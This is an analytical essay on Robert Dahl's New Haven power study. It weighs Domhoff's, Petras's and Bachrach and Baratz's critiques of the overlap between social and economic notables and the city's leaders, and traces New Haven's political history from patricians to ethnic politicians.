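Domhoff mainly complained that the ball produced too short a list, but he also argued that many of the people on it did not belong there. Some guests from 1951 might have retired or died by 1958, the year of Dahl's business list. Some might have been friends and relatives from out of town. Almost a third of the guests in 1958 and 1959 were Yale administrators or professors, a group unlikely to include many business leaders.

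Removing such people cannot raise the number of matches above 24, but it can make those 24 a larger share of the remaining families. Domhoff could not check the 1951 list, which had gone missing, but he found 198 couples or individuals for the other two years, so 1951 can have added only about 33 of the 231 families. The overlap is 12 per cent without those families, and at most 18 per cent if the Yale guests are also removed.

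Nobody knows how many guests came from out of town. At the extreme, if every guest who belonged to none of the clubs came from out of town and every Yale guest belonged to a club, about 73 families would remain, and the 24 matches would be about a third of them. So even if all three objections had the largest possible effect, most of the remaining families would not include an Economic Notable.

The objection about Yale is also weaker than it looks. Domhoff himself lists eleven Yale trustees, officers and professors who were directors of local businesses. Seven of them sat on the boards of banks or savings institutions, which would generally have qualified them as Economic Notables under Dahl's rules. The Yale guests who had no such position should also be counted, because a professor with high standing and no role in business is an example of the dispersed inequality Dahl was trying to measure.

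Domhoff objected to four groups on the business list, 74 people in total. Fourteen had died or given up their directorships between 1958 and 1959, so that discrepancy arose only because he and Dahl used different years. Eight were executives of companies with headquarters elsewhere. Another 22 were directors of two small commercial banks, and 30 were local property owners and small businesspeople, such as car dealers, motel owners and owners of apartment houses. Removing all 74 would still leave the overlap with the ball at no more than 15 per cent of the business list.

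Domhoff had a point about the banks. Dahl included every bank director but not every director of an industrial company and, according to Domhoff, gave no reason for the difference. However, the two small banks had assets of $12.9 million and $3.5 million, well above the $1 million that Domhoff required for his own network, so their size alone would not have excluded them. By his account, they had no connection to the dominant businesses or the exclusive clubs. Leaving people out for that reason makes a high overlap more likely, because it partly selects people by the quality that the comparison is supposed to measure.

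Whether the property owners belong on the list depends on its purpose. Domhoff called their holdings relatively small, and they were small compared with those of a utility or a large bank. But Dahl's rule for property owners required holdings of at least $250,000, more than ninety times what the median New Haven family earned in 1949. Domhoff was looking for a cohesive business community, which would not include a motel owner with no connection to the banks. Dahl was asking how the city's resources were distributed, and for that purpose the motel owner was an economically powerful citizen.

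### Businessmen whom the clubs excluded

Many of the small bankers and property owners were Jewish or Italian American. According to Domhoff, the clubs admitted no Jews and few Italian Americans. He argued that these businessmen could not have appeared on a list drawn from the same Protestant society, so including them in the comparison made a low overlap inevitable.

Dahl replied in a 1979 review of Domhoff's book. By Domhoff's account, Dahl accused him in the review of excluding Jews and Italians, when it was New Haven's social notables who had excluded them. Domhoff traced the accusation to a draft by Nelson Polsby, a former student of Dahl's. By the same account, Polsby changed the text in response to Domhoff's criticism before publishing it in the 1980 edition of *Community Power and Political Theory*, but did not tell Dahl. Domhoff calls Polsby a "hatchet man" in the same passage, and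 this is only one side's version of a bitter quarrel.

If Dahl did write this, he was wrong to blame Domhoff for the clubs' prejudice, but he would have had a good argument about method. A man who owned a lot of property but could not join the Lawn Club because he was Jewish ranked high in property but low in social standing. If a researcher drops him from the economic list because high society would not accept him, the count omits a real case in which the two were separate. Domhoff's figure of 43 per cent avoids this problem because it covers everyone on Dahl's business list, including the businessmen whom the clubs excluded.

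This kind of separation is not a sign of an open society. Jewish and Italian businessmen lacked social standing because the people who had it, many of whom also held the most important positions in local business, refused to share it. According to Domhoff, the clubs slowly began to admit successful businessmen from these groups in the 1960s and 1970s. Each new member who already owned a large business or substantial property would have increased the overlap between social and economic notables. By this measure, New Haven's inequalities could have become more cumulative as its clubs became less prejudiced.

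## How often notables held office or shaped decisions

Even if different people led New Haven's high society and its businesses, the two groups might still have run the city between them. To check for this, Dahl counted the posts that people on his lists held in the three issue-areas in 1957 and 1958, and how many of those people qualified as leaders.

### Posts held in 1957 and 1958

*Who Governs?* reports that Social Notables held 28 of more than a thousand posts and Economic Notables held 54. Most of the notables' posts were in redevelopment, where Dahl calculated that Social Notables held 27 times as many as they would have by chance.

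Only the 27 in this table is Dahl's own multiple, but the others can be worked out from it. Social Notables held 24 of the 435 redevelopment posts, or 5.5 per cent, so the share expected by chance must have been about 0.2 per cent, or one post in 490. Multiplying 490 by the 231 names on the list gives a base of about 113,000 people, a plausible number of adults for a city of some 160,000. Applying the same base to Dahl's counts gives the other multiples.

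| Issue-area | Posts | Social Notables | Times chance share | Economic Notables | Times chance share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elective and party offices | Nearly 500 | 2 (0.4%) | 2 | 6 (1.2%) | 6 |
| Public education | 131 | 2 (1.5%) | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Urban redevelopment | 435 | 24 (5.5%) | 27 | 48 (11.0%) | 52 |

Notables had no monopoly on office in any field. People on neither list of notables held more than 98 per cent of the elective and party offices and at least 83 per cent of the redevelopment posts.

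But notables were not scarce in these positions, given how small the two groups were. Random selection would have given each group about one elective or party office. Economic Notables held six. Social Notables held two, which could easily be luck. Economic Notables held no education posts, but chance would have given them only about a quarter of one, so their absence means very little. If nobody held two redevelopment posts, about one in ten Social Notables and one in five Economic Notables held one.

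Domhoff applies the figure of 27 to social and economic notables together and says that they made up 10 per cent of the participants. This does not fit the counts well, since Economic Notables alone held 11 per cent of the posts. On the table's base, the multiple for the two lists combined is between 28 and 42, depending on how many posts people on both lists held. It is close to 27 only if every Social Notable who held a redevelopment post was also an Economic Notable.

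Most of these posts carried little authority. Many of the notables sat on the Citizens Action Commission, a body of prominent citizens that officially advised the city on redevelopment. Dahl thought it mostly approved what Mayor Lee put before it, so he gave little weight to the high multiple.

The three counts also seem to omit the posts that mattered most to business, the seats on the Board of Finance, because these were filled by appointment and belonged to neither the schools nor redevelopment. In *Two Faces of Power* (1962), Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz, the best known of the critics whom Wolfinger called neo-elitists, quoted Dahl's statement (pages 81 and 82) that Economic Notables mainly wanted to prevent tax increases, and that their best weapons were usually the mayor and the Board of Finance. Mayors appointed businessmen to the board to create confidence in their financial policies.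 As Domhoff explains, the board prepared each department's budget, and the elected aldermen could cut its figures but not raise them.

Domhoff concludes that business had a "hammerlock" on the school system. This goes too far, because the mayor chose the board's members and could have chosen others. But a few seats on a board that could hold down every department's spending may have mattered more than 48 places on redevelopment committees, even though a count of posts weights them all equally.

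### The fifty leaders

Holding office is a poor guide to influence, since a committee member may do nothing and a private citizen may get a plan stopped. Dahl therefore used a "rough test" of overt or covert influence (page 66), which measured how often a person initiated an important policy despite opposition, vetoed a policy that others had initiated, or initiated a policy that nobody opposed.

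Fifty people passed this test, and eight of them were Social Notables. Two of the eight ranked among the top five in an issue-area, both in education. Social Notables made up 16% of the fifty leaders, which would correspond to 2.4 of the fifteen places in the three top fives. So they were about as common at the top as among leaders in general.

Both were in education, which is odd given Dahl's remark (page 70) that most Social Notables living in the city sent their children to private schools and so had little interest in the public ones. Social Notables reached their highest rank in the schools, although critics have used this remark to argue that the schools were a poor place to look for an elite.

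According to Domhoff, Economic Notables played no part in the eight school decisions that Dahl reconstructed. These decisions included an eye-testing program, new procedures for promoting teachers and a proposal to spend more on school libraries. Dahl gave Lee and his staff most of the credit for redevelopment. He described the Economic Notables as "simply one of the many groups" whose members occasionally influenced officials (page 72), and he thought much the same was true of half a dozen other groups.

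Dahl wrote (page 75) that notables, like other groups from Black residents of Dixwell Avenue to schoolteachers, sometimes had their way and sometimes did not. This comparison is hard to accept. *Power in New Haven* (1972), a reassessment of Dahl's study, quotes the critic C. T. Burtenshaw's reply that no decision-maker from 1950 to 1957 appears to have been Black. A group that made up just one adult in twenty would have supplied two or three of the fifty leaders by chance. The Social Notables supplied eight, although they made up only one adult in 490.

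The test depends on how often people succeeded, so someone who won several small school decisions could outrank a banker who blocked one very large project. It is also unclear what Dahl meant by a veto. *Power in New Haven* takes it to mean that one person or a minority stopped a measure, and suggests that the natural counterpart of initiating a policy would be initiating successful opposition to it. If only one person or a minority can veto, someone who organized a majority to defeat a plan might not count as a leader.

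A more serious problem is that getting a policy adopted usually takes more than one person. The same article gives the example of Sydney Silverman, a British member of parliament whose bill to abolish hanging was going to fail until the government rearranged the parliamentary timetable. Dahl's test would count the bill as a success for Silverman, although he could not have passed it alone. Similarly, in New Haven in the 1960s, after Dahl's study, the rebuilding of the city center looked like a failure until Lee persuaded the department store Macy's to open a branch. One of his administrators said it would have been "just awful" otherwise. The test would count this as a success for Lee but give Macy's no credit for agreeing, though the store could have ruined the plan by refusing.

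### Three ways to measure the same overlap

The eight Social Notables among the fifty leaders look few or many depending on what one divides by. Let n be the number of people on both lists, L the number of leaders, S the number of Social Notables and N the population. Then:

share of leaders who were notables = n / L = 8 / 50 = 16%

share of notables who were leaders = n / S = 8 / 231 = 3.5%

overrepresentation = (n / L) / (S / N) = 16% / 0.204% = about 78

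The last figure can also be calculated without estimating the population. Social Notables made up 5.5 per cent of the people in redevelopment posts and 16 per cent of the leaders, a share 2.9 times as high. By Dahl's multiple, they were 27 times as likely as the average adult to hold a redevelopment post, so they were about 78 times (27 × 2.9) as likely to be a leader.

It helps to compare these results with what chance would produce and with the most extreme case possible:

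| | Leaders who were Social Notables | Social Notables who were leaders | Overrepresentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 0.2% | 0.04% | 1 |
| Dahl's count | 16% | 3.5% | 78 |
| Every leader a Social Notable | 100% | 22% | 490 |

The finding that only 3.5 per cent of Social Notables were leaders is a poor argument against elite rule (see the bottom row). There were 231 notables and only fifty leaders, so at least 78 per cent of notables would not have been leaders even if notables had filled every place. The figure does show that high standing alone gave most notables no direct say in these decisions. Whether a few of them ruled depends on the share of leaders who were notables. That share was only 16 per cent, so Dahl was right that most leaders came from outside high society.

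The figure of 78 shows that the chances of becoming a leader were extremely unequal. This is compatible with the absence of a ruling class, and it does not contradict Dahl, who never said that New Haven had reached political equality. But it makes the notables look much less like one ordinary group among many than his prose does.

Social Notables' share also rose with the level of influence. They held under 3 per cent of the posts Dahl counted but made up 16 per cent of the leaders. If high society had mainly supplied respectable names for committees, its share should have been lower among the leaders. Only eight leaders were Notables, too few for a precise estimate, and some leaders may have held none of these posts, but the difference is too large to ignore.

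All three measures depend on who counts as a notable. Domhoff estimated that his much longer list of club families covered 0.8 per cent of the county's population. If that list had included sixteen of the fifty leaders instead of eight, the notables' share of the leaders would have doubled to 32 per cent, but their overrepresentation would have fallen to about 40 times their share of the population. The same figures would then have supported both a critic who said that high society was twice as prominent among leaders as Dahl had found and a defender who said that its advantage was only half as large.

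### Specialists and the mayor

Dahl also asked whether the same people were influential in different issue-areas. Only three of the fifty leaders had succeeded in more than one: Lee, his redevelopment chief Edward Logue, and Lee's Republican predecessor as mayor, William Celentano. Among subleaders, the overlap between issue-areas was only 2 to 9 per cent.

All three people who had successes in more than one of the three areas (the parties, the schools and redevelopment) were public officials. This is good evidence against the claim that a small group of private citizens settled everything. If a few bankers had been directing all three areas, at least one of them should have had successes in two.

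Specialization is weaker evidence against rule by a social class, because members of a class can divide the work. A school board member, a party chairman and a redevelopment lawyer could belong to the same clubs and want the same things without taking part in one another's decisions. In New Haven, this looks unlikely mainly because 42 of the 50 leaders were not Social Notables. Specialization and the low share of notables together are stronger evidence than either alone.

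Most leaders in New Haven worked in one field, but one elected official, Mayor Lee, influenced several. *Who Governs?* describes the city under Lee (page 189) as an executive-centered "grand coalition of coalitions". In the extreme form of this pattern (page 187), only the chief executive has great influence in every allied group, and the other leaders depend on him more than he depends on them. The parties were an exception because they kept competing for office. Influence had become less tied to wealth and standing, but under Lee it was more concentrated than the small overlap between fields suggests.

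### From low overlap to no ruling elite

Dahl argued, roughly, that if notables ruled New Haven, they had to do so by holding office or by getting policies adopted or blocked. Few notables did either, and most of the people who did were not notables. Those people had succeeded in different fields, so they did not form a single group. Dahl concluded that no single elite governed the city. Critics have disputed almost every step of this argument.

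A group can get its way with few members in government, so a low count does not by itself show that the notables were weak. A single leader from high society, rather than eight, could have served their interests if that leader had been powerful enough. But anyone who argues that the notables got their way despite their small numbers has to explain the other 42 leaders. Either the notables defeated these leaders when the two sides disagreed, in which case the notables should have vetoed some proposals and successfully initiated others, or the 42 were themselves serving the notables.

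Domhoff thinks Mayor Lee was "carrying water" for Yale and the downtown businesses. In his view they had backed redevelopment before anyone else, whereas Dahl thought Lee had made it happen. Counting notables cannot settle the disagreement, because the count would be the same whether Lee served the notables or controlled them.

Where the notables lived also affected the counts. Both parties required their leaders to live in the city, and most notables lived in the suburbs, so Domhoff says most of them could not have held party office. This is a fair criticism of any claim that voters or party workers had rejected them, but it is less damaging than it appears because about a third of the notables did live in New Haven. If the same was true of the Economic Notables alone, about 79 of them were eligible. Six held elective or party office, which is about one in thirteen of those eligible, compared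 with roughly one in 225 among all adults.

The residence rule affects Dahl's two conclusions differently. His first, that different people held office and wealth, is true whatever kept rich suburbanites out of office. For his second, that the rich did not rule, the reason matters, because someone who cannot be a party chairman can still give money to one. Domhoff says that notables took part indirectly, through campaign finance and talks with the mayor. Dahl's test of influence had no residence requirement, so it could in principle have detected a suburban banker who got a policy adopted or stopped, but it would have missed one whose donation made a candidate more sympathetic to business in general.

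Some critics doubt that the notables cared about these decisions. The notables had little reason to fight over eye tests in schools their own children did not attend, and Domhoff thinks it made no difference to them which candidate a party nominated. The counts partly support this view, since Economic Notables held no posts in education but 48 in redevelopment, the field with the most obvious value to business. Averaging the three areas therefore makes them look less active than they were where their interests were at stake.

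Wolfinger replied that Economic Notables had an interest in the city's politics wherever they lived, because Dahl had selected them for their control of property there. He added that rich people do not always want to be involved. The Lynds had found that a very wealthy family in Muncie, which they called "Y", took no part in civic affairs. Neither point makes the school decisions a good test of whether an elite ruled. Both sides can accept redevelopment as a good test, however, because it was enormous. By 1966 New Haven's program came to $790 per resident, compared with an average of about $54 for all cities. The case against a ruling elite therefore rests mostly on redevelopment, and the party and school posts add much less to it than one might expect from there being hundreds of them.

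### Influence that the counts could miss

The objection about covert influence is harder to answer. Dahl meant his test to capture such influence, but Bachrach and Baratz thought he had misread why the Citizens Action Commission never vetoed Lee's proposals. Dahl noted (page 137) that Lee was very good at judging what its members would support or reject, and he took the absence of vetoes as a sign of their weakness. Bachrach and Baratz argued that the commission, or the interests it represented, might have been so powerful that Lee proposed nothing it would oppose.

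The wording of the influence test makes this problem worse because it counts initiating a policy that nobody opposes as a success. If Lee dropped every plan that the bankers would have fought and proposed only the rest, the test would record many successes for Lee and none for the bankers.

Wolfinger answered that the commission's failure to object was only one part of Dahl's evidence about redevelopment. He added that by the early 1960s people in New Haven had come to see the commission as controlled by the mayor. This argument is slightly awkward for a pluralist because it relies on reputation, and Dahl had criticized Hunter for using that kind of evidence. Wolfinger's better point was that Lee worried constantly about the next election, which Wolfinger saw during his own time with Lee and his lieutenants. Lee was anticipating the reactions of voters as well as businessmen. Determining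 which group limited him more would require cases in which the two wanted different things, and a list of his successes does not identify those cases.

Dahl's own files contain some contrary evidence. Domhoff, who had access to the interview transcripts, quotes an assistant's notes on a conversation with Harold Grabino of the city's Redevelopment Agency. Grabino said that nothing happened in New Haven without the approval of the First New Haven National Bank. He first attributed this to the bank's control of investment money, but then changed his mind and told the assistant to look at who sat on its board. The assistant wrote that Grabino's remark sounded like a quotation from Hunter.

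Grabino's general claim is one official's opinion. Even if Lee needed the bank's support, he also needed voters and federal money, so that need does not mean he took the bank's orders. But Grabino also gave a specific example. The city generally planned to lease the land in one of its projects, but the bank wanted to own its site, and Grabino said it would. That would be an exception to public policy for a private firm, the kind of success Dahl's test was supposed to record. Because it concerned the terms for one site, it shows that the bank could protect its own interests, but not that it directed the program.

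Reputed elites can also lose on important issues. Wolfinger cites a study of Seattle by the sociologist Delbert Miller, who used Hunter's method and identified a "power structure" of big businessmen. The most important issue during Miller's research was a proposed right-to-work law, which would have stopped unions and employers from making union membership a condition of employment. Most of the top businessmen favored it but were afraid to say so in public, and it failed. If these men had been secretly running Seattle, they should have won on this issue.

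Bachrach and Baratz also replied that domination need not involve a secret plan. People may dominate without knowing it, because nobody has ever seriously challenged them. Dahl had conceded in 1958 that an elite might shape opinion so thoroughly that the public's agreement with it was false, but he insisted that one would still have to show this through actual decisions. If neither the rulers nor the ruled are aware of the relationship, interviews will not reveal it, and Bachrach and Baratz accepted in a later book that direct questioning would be of little use. Their objection shows that Dahl had not ruled out every kind of elite, but it gives no positive reason to think that New Haven had one. Politicians seldom keep the kind of evidence that would settle the matter, such as a record of the plans Lee considered and abandoned.

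### John Golden, party boss and bank director

The city's Democratic boss, John Golden, was also a bank director, which made him an Economic Notable. He therefore belonged to both of the groups Dahl was comparing, and he was presumably one of the six Economic Notables who held elective or party office. In Domhoff's summary, Dahl found that party leaders chose the mayoral candidates without help from any notables. But one could equally say that an Economic Notable ran the party that nominated Lee for mayor.

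Golden is an exception to the separation of economic position and political office, but Dahl's definition of dispersed inequality allows exceptions. In a count of the overlap, he adds one, the same as a businessman with a minor party post, although control of a party organization carried far more power. All three measures have this weakness when the numbers are small. Domhoff's version of the business community also left out the directors of two small banks. If Golden's bank was one of them, a list meant to identify the city's real economic powers excluded the man who best combined a bank directorship with political power.

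The objection that one notable can act for all applies best to Golden, who was both a bank director and a Democratic Party boss. It therefore matters whether his position at the bank gave him power in the party or his success in politics got him a seat on the board. He would probably have kept his hold on the party without the directorship, since convention delegates and ward workers had little reason to care who sat on a bank's board. It is less clear that a bank would have wanted him as a director if he had not been a party boss.

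The Democratic Party's actions under Golden's leadership are better evidence. The party nominated Lee and got him elected, and Dahl wrote (page 79) that most of the Economic Notables had originally opposed him. If Golden was the Notables' agent in the party, he served them badly in its most important choice.

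## From patricians to entrepreneurs to ethnic politicians, 1784 to the 1950s

A party boss like John Golden, who came from no old family and whose organization depended on immigrants' votes, would have had no place in the New Haven of 1800. Dahl began his book by explaining how such a career became possible. He described a change "from oligarchy to pluralism" (page 11) that started after New Haven became a city in 1784 and happened in two steps. First, manufacturers took over wealth and office, while the old families kept their social standing. Then politicians from immigrant working families, whom Dahl called "ex-plebes", took office from the manufacturers because voters preferred them.

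In simplified form, Dahl's account of who led in each resource looks like this:

| Period | Public office | Popularity with voters | Wealth | Social standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1784–1842 | Patricians | Patricians | Patricians | Patricians |
| 1842–1900 | Entrepreneurs | Entrepreneurs | Entrepreneurs | Old families |
| 1900–1950s | Ex-plebes | Ex-plebes | Business leaders | Old families |

Dahl's main evidence is for the first column and consists of a list of the mayors from 1784 to 1953, with their parties and occupations. He had much less information about the other three columns before the 1950s.

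### The patricians

The patricians were a few families who belonged to the Congregational church, sent their sons to Yale and mostly supported the Federalist party. Three men held the mayor's office for the city's first 38 years. The career of the third, Elizur Goodrich, shows how closely political office, merchants' support and ties to Yale were linked. In 1801 he lost his post as the port's collector of customs because President Jefferson was undoing the appointments John Adams had made at the end of his term. According to *Who Governs?*, merchants representing "more than seven-eighths" of the port wrote to Jefferson in support of Goodrich, and Yale quickly made him a professor of law. He was mayor from 1803 to 1822.

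Connecticut's voting rules made such men hard to remove. Property qualifications kept many of the poorest men from voting. Voters chose the upper house of the state legislature on paper ballots, but anyone who backed a candidate outside the approved twelve had to do so in public. Some men cast blank ballots in protest. In 1801 the legislature passed the Stand-Up Law, under which voters made nominations by standing or raising their hands, so a man who owed money to a Federalist merchant could not oppose the merchant's candidate without the merchant seeing it.

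Dahl thought the patricians also benefited from deference, since most people accepted that such families had a right to govern. This is hard to judge while voting was open, because voters who feared the patricians and voters who deferred to them would have raised their hands for the same candidates. Episcopalians, Baptists and other religious dissenters joined with Jefferson's party against the established church, and a new state constitution in 1818 disestablished the church and loosened the property requirement for voting. The secret ballot followed in 1826, but patricians kept winning the mayor's office for another sixteen years. Fear of being seen cannot explain those victories, so deference probably contributed, though the old families may also have lacked serious rivals until manufacturing produced some.

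Petras thought Dahl had exaggerated the patricians' control. Between 1793 and 1839 the city had six Federalist mayors and six from the opposing party. Only 26 per cent of the population was Congregationalist in 1787. Roger Sherman, the first mayor, was a farmer's son who had worked as a shoemaker. Petras also complained, with reason, that Dahl never showed how wealthy each mayor was.

The religious figure supports Dahl more than Petras. If a quarter of the people belonged to the church that supplied most of the city's leaders, that looks more like an oligarchy than an open system. Party labels are also a poor guide to how open the system was. Samuel Bishop, one of the six mayors from the opposing party, was already mayor, town clerk and a judge when Jefferson chose him to replace Goodrich as collector, so he was hardly an outsider. Sherman is a better example for Petras, but by 1784 he had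 become a lawyer and judge and had signed the Declaration of Independence. A poor man's son could evidently join the group that held everything, but such social mobility is compatible with cumulative inequality. Petras is also inconsistent, writing first that a ruling class had used the early town meeting as its instrument (page 5) and later that early New Haven seemed pluralistic (page 13).

### The entrepreneurs

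The break from patrician rule came in 1842, when Philip Galpin, a carpet manufacturer, became mayor. For most of the next six decades New Haven's mayors were businessmen, and many had started with very little. Chauncey Jerome, a blacksmith's son, made a fortune from cheap brass clocks and became mayor in 1854. His company failed soon afterward and he died poor. James English began as a carpenter's apprentice, grew rich in lumber and clocks, and served as a congressman, governor and United States senator, though he was never mayor.

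Dahl connected their success to industry and party competition. Factories created fortunes independent of the old families. Parties that had to win contested elections wanted candidates with wide appeal, and a man who had begun as an apprentice suited voters who believed in equality. The old families kept their social position and their ties to Yale, but these advantages no longer got them elected mayor.

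This was a real separation, though one group still held most political resources. The formula given earlier for the spread of people's totals allows a rough comparison of the periods. Take five resources: wealth, office, popularity, standing and education. Suppose all five went together under the patricians, so that the average correlation between pairs was 1. Under the entrepreneurs, suppose wealth, office and popularity went together, standing and education went together, and the two clusters were unrelated. Four of the ten pairs then have a correlation of 1 and the other six 0, for an average of 0.4. If the ex-plebes then separated office and popularity from wealth, only two pairs still go together and the average falls to 0.2.

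By this measure, which counts every resource equally, the entrepreneurs' period was less than half as cumulative as the patricians'. But social standing and a Yale education had evidently stopped winning elections by the 1840s, and if they were of little use elsewhere in politics, the entrepreneurs held nearly every resource that mattered. Joseph Sargent, mayor in the early 1890s, also owned one of the city's largest factories, and his low standing with the old families of Hillhouse Avenue made little difference to the people who worked for him.

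The separation of wealth from social standing may not have lasted either. Newly rich families tend to gain social standing after a generation or two, and Domhoff found that by the 1950s most of the city's best-connected businessmen belonged to its exclusive clubs.

### Immigrants and their politicians

By 1870, 28 per cent of New Haven's residents were foreign-born, and the Irish were the largest group. They had little money or social standing, but the men could become citizens and vote. In 1899 the city elected Cornelius Driscoll, a lawyer from an Irish immigrant family, as mayor. From then on, politicians of immigrant descent usually held the office.

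The Irish benefited especially from city government. In a 1933 survey they made up 13 per cent of the families but held nearly half of the city's government jobs. An Irish family was about six times as likely as a non-Irish one to have someone in such a job. These were mostly ordinary posts, so the figure shows that the Irish had privileged access to public employment but is much weaker evidence about whether they controlled policy. It is still some of Dahl's best evidence for dispersed inequality, because a group that ranked low in wealth and social standing led in a resource that mattered to a great many people, particularly in the Depression.

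Italians arrived later and found the Irish already in charge of the Democratic party. Republican leaders courted them, and in 1945 the city elected its first Italian American mayor, the Republican William Celentano, a funeral director. Dahl used this split to argue that ethnic politics was more than class politics. The Italians were generally poorer than the Irish. If voters had followed their economic interests, the Italians should have been at least as Democratic as the Irish, but many voted Republican.

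The argument shows that class did not determine how people voted, but not that ethnic loyalties alone did. Stone and his coauthor Robert Whelan cite Martin Shefter's work on nineteenth-century New York, which found that ordinary voters divided according to the appeals rival leaders made to them, whatever values they had brought from home. New Haven fits this pattern fairly well, since Italians became Republicans partly because Republicans chose to offer them nominations.

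### Assimilation in three stages

Dahl expected ethnic politics to be temporary and described three stages that a group passes through. In the first, nearly everyone in the group is working-class and depends on politicians from groups that arrived earlier. In the second, according to *Who Governs?*, the group becomes more varied in income and politics. Some members enter the middle class, new divisions cut across the old loyalty, and a politician from the group can no longer win on ethnic identity alone. In the third, members are spread across economic levels in roughly the same proportions as everyone else. Many have friends and spouses from other groups, and Dahl thought ethnic appeals often struck such people as "embarrassing or meaningless", a phrase that Time's *The New Melting Pot* quotes.

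He gave rough dates for each group:

| Group | First stage | Second stage | Third stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germans | 1840–1880 | 1880–1920 | From 1920 |
| Irish | 1840–1890 | 1890–1930 | From 1930 |
| Russians, mainly Jewish | 1880–1920 | 1920–1940 | From 1940 |
| Italians | 1880–1930 | 1930–1950 | From 1950 |
| Black residents | 1784–1950 | From 1950 | Not yet |

Dahl's dates for the third stage fit poorly with his other evidence. The Irish supposedly entered it in 1930, but three years later they still held nearly four times their share of city jobs. The Italians supposedly entered it in 1950, yet when Mayor Richard Lee ran for re-election in 1957, he brought in the boxer Rocky Marciano to help with the Italian vote. Lee won by two to one and may not have needed the help, but he was an experienced politician and evidently did not think that Italian voters found such gestures embarrassing.

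Wolfinger, who had worked with Dahl in New Haven, also doubted that the political effects of ethnicity would fade on this schedule. His 1965 article on the subject was titled *The Development and Persistence of Ethnic Voting*. *Ethnic Dynamics in American Society* reports one explanation for why these effects persist. The people most eager to assimilate move to the suburbs, while successful people who choose to stay in the old neighborhood are often those most attached to the group. A city's ethnic politics could then remain strong even as the group as a whole assimilated. The same text also suggests that the debate may rest on a false problem, since neither Dahl's theory nor Wolfinger's alternatives would be needed if assimilation was not happening.

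Dahl thought that by the 1950s the city was ready for politicians he called the "new men". Ethnic politicians had mostly offered benefits to one person or group, such as a job, a contract or a place on the party ticket. The new men offered benefits meant for everyone, such as a rebuilt downtown, and relied on planners and other experts. His example was Lee, who grew up in a cold-water apartment, the son of a worker at the Winchester rifle factory, but built his career on redevelopment.

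Petras questioned whether the benefits of redevelopment were shared, pointing out that companies got cleared land in good locations while, by Dahl's own account, several hundred slum dwellers and a handful of small businessmen lost their homes or premises. Stone and Whelan cite Herbert Gans's *The Urban Villagers* (1962), which found that working-class residents of Boston's West End and the planners rebuilding it saw the world in radically different ways. If assimilation had given most city people the same middle-class values, as Dahl's theory supposed, the two groups should have understood each other better.

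Stone and Whelan also explain the new men differently. After the Second World War, cars and suburbs threatened downtown business districts, and in Chicago, Pittsburgh, St. Louis and many other cities, businessmen and party politicians who had long been enemies joined forces to rebuild them. Lee boasted that his alliance had "the biggest set of muscles in New Haven", because its members controlled wealth, banks, industries and labor. This explanation is more convincing than Dahl's, which relies on assimilation, because similar alliances formed at about the same time in cities whose ethnic groups had arrived in different orders and at different dates. Assimilation may still have made Lee's job easier.

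The old politics continued alongside the new. Lee kept the aldermen out of redevelopment by using an agency that answered to him and drew most of its money from federal and foundation grants. But he could not get a new city charter, and his authority over much of the rest of city government remained weak. Stone and Whelan take this as an example of what the political scientists Karen Orren and Stephen Skowronek call "intercurrence", the coexistence of political arrangements that began at different times and often conflict. On this view, it is misleading to divide the city's history into periods that each belong to one kind of leader. Businessmen, for example, still sat on the Board of Finance half a century after losing the mayor's office.

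### Whether a change in officeholders was a change in power

Dahl's history depends on the assumption that whoever became mayor also had power in the city. Petras mainly objected that the office could change hands without a shift in power. He noted that law was the most common occupation among both the patrician and the ex-plebe mayors. The early lawyers had often taught at Yale or worked for small merchants and farmers, but he thought the later ones were more likely to have served corporations or rich clients. In his view, the mayoralty had passed from professionals to manufacturers to white-collar workers without leaving the middle class. Only one mayor in the ex-plebe period, John Murphy of the cigar workers' union, represented organized labor.

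Counting only one labor mayor understates labor's strength, because Murphy held the office from 1932 to 1945, about a quarter of the period. Still, Petras was right that a mayor's origins are weak evidence of whose interests the mayor serves. A blacksmith's son who owns a clock factory may think about wages much as other factory owners do.

Petras also explained why the social origins of mayors might change without the city becoming more democratic. When factory owners were local and sold to local markets, they needed the city government to help business expand and to deal with unions, so they ran for office themselves. Once companies had become national and important decisions had moved to Washington and to distant head offices, the rich no longer wanted city offices, and people of lower status filled them.

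He supported this with the Lynds' research in Muncie, where two leading families had fought over political leadership in the 1890s and early 1900s. By the 1930s the mayor, the judge and the councilmen had lost much of their prestige to businessmen, and men of lower status had replaced the leading families in office. Muncie had few immigrants, so if the same change happened there as in New Haven, ethnic politics cannot be the whole reason for it. A decline in the value of office could explain both cases.

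The comparison is clever, but it rests on a single small town, and the two explanations are compatible. Immigrant voters may have pushed New Haven's businessmen out of office at the same time as national markets were giving them less reason to stay. A record of how often prominent businessmen ran for mayor around 1900 and lost would help. Dahl was probably right if many ran and lost, and Petras if they simply stopped running. Businessmen stayed on the Board of Finance, which suggests that they were selective about which offices they gave up.

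Dahl could answer from his studies of decisions that the mayor's office was still important, since Lee used it to start rebuilding downtown even though most of the leading businessmen had at first opposed him. Petras replied that companies had been thinking of leaving New Haven and that Lee's initiative was "essentially adaptive" to their interests. But any mayor would have faced the risk of companies leaving. That risk explains why a mayor would want to rebuild downtown, but not why Lee managed to do it on such a scale.

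The problem with Dahl's answer is that his decision studies cover only the end of the period. He had no comparable studies for 1800 or 1880, so he compared the power of mayors and businessmen in the 1950s with the social backgrounds of earlier officeholders. This is close to the method he had criticized in Mills. He could not interview the patricians, but council minutes and newspapers might have shown who got their way over taxes, schools or the harbor.

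The gap matters less for the patricians than for their successors. If the same families held the offices, the money, the pulpits and the college, no rival group had the means to control the officeholders from outside, and a list of mayors is a fairly good guide to who had power. The list is a much worse guide once these resources belong to different people, because someone with another resource may be influencing the mayor. Dahl's evidence is therefore reasonably strong for the years before 1842, when he thought one group held all these resources, and for the 1950s, whose decisions he studied directly. It is weakest for the century between, when he believed the resources became divided among different groups.

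Petras raised another historical objection, which applies even to the decision studies. Suppose the owners of industry have won most disputes for a hundred years and have accumulated $100 million in property and wide authority over the economy. If a union then wins a raise of five cents, a researcher who looks only at that year will record a victory for the union. Petras thought such a victory is little evidence of who has more power unless it reverses some of the earlier advantage. This is persuasive about wealth, where gains accumulate, but less so about political office, since the Federalists' long run of victories did not save them once they began losing elections.

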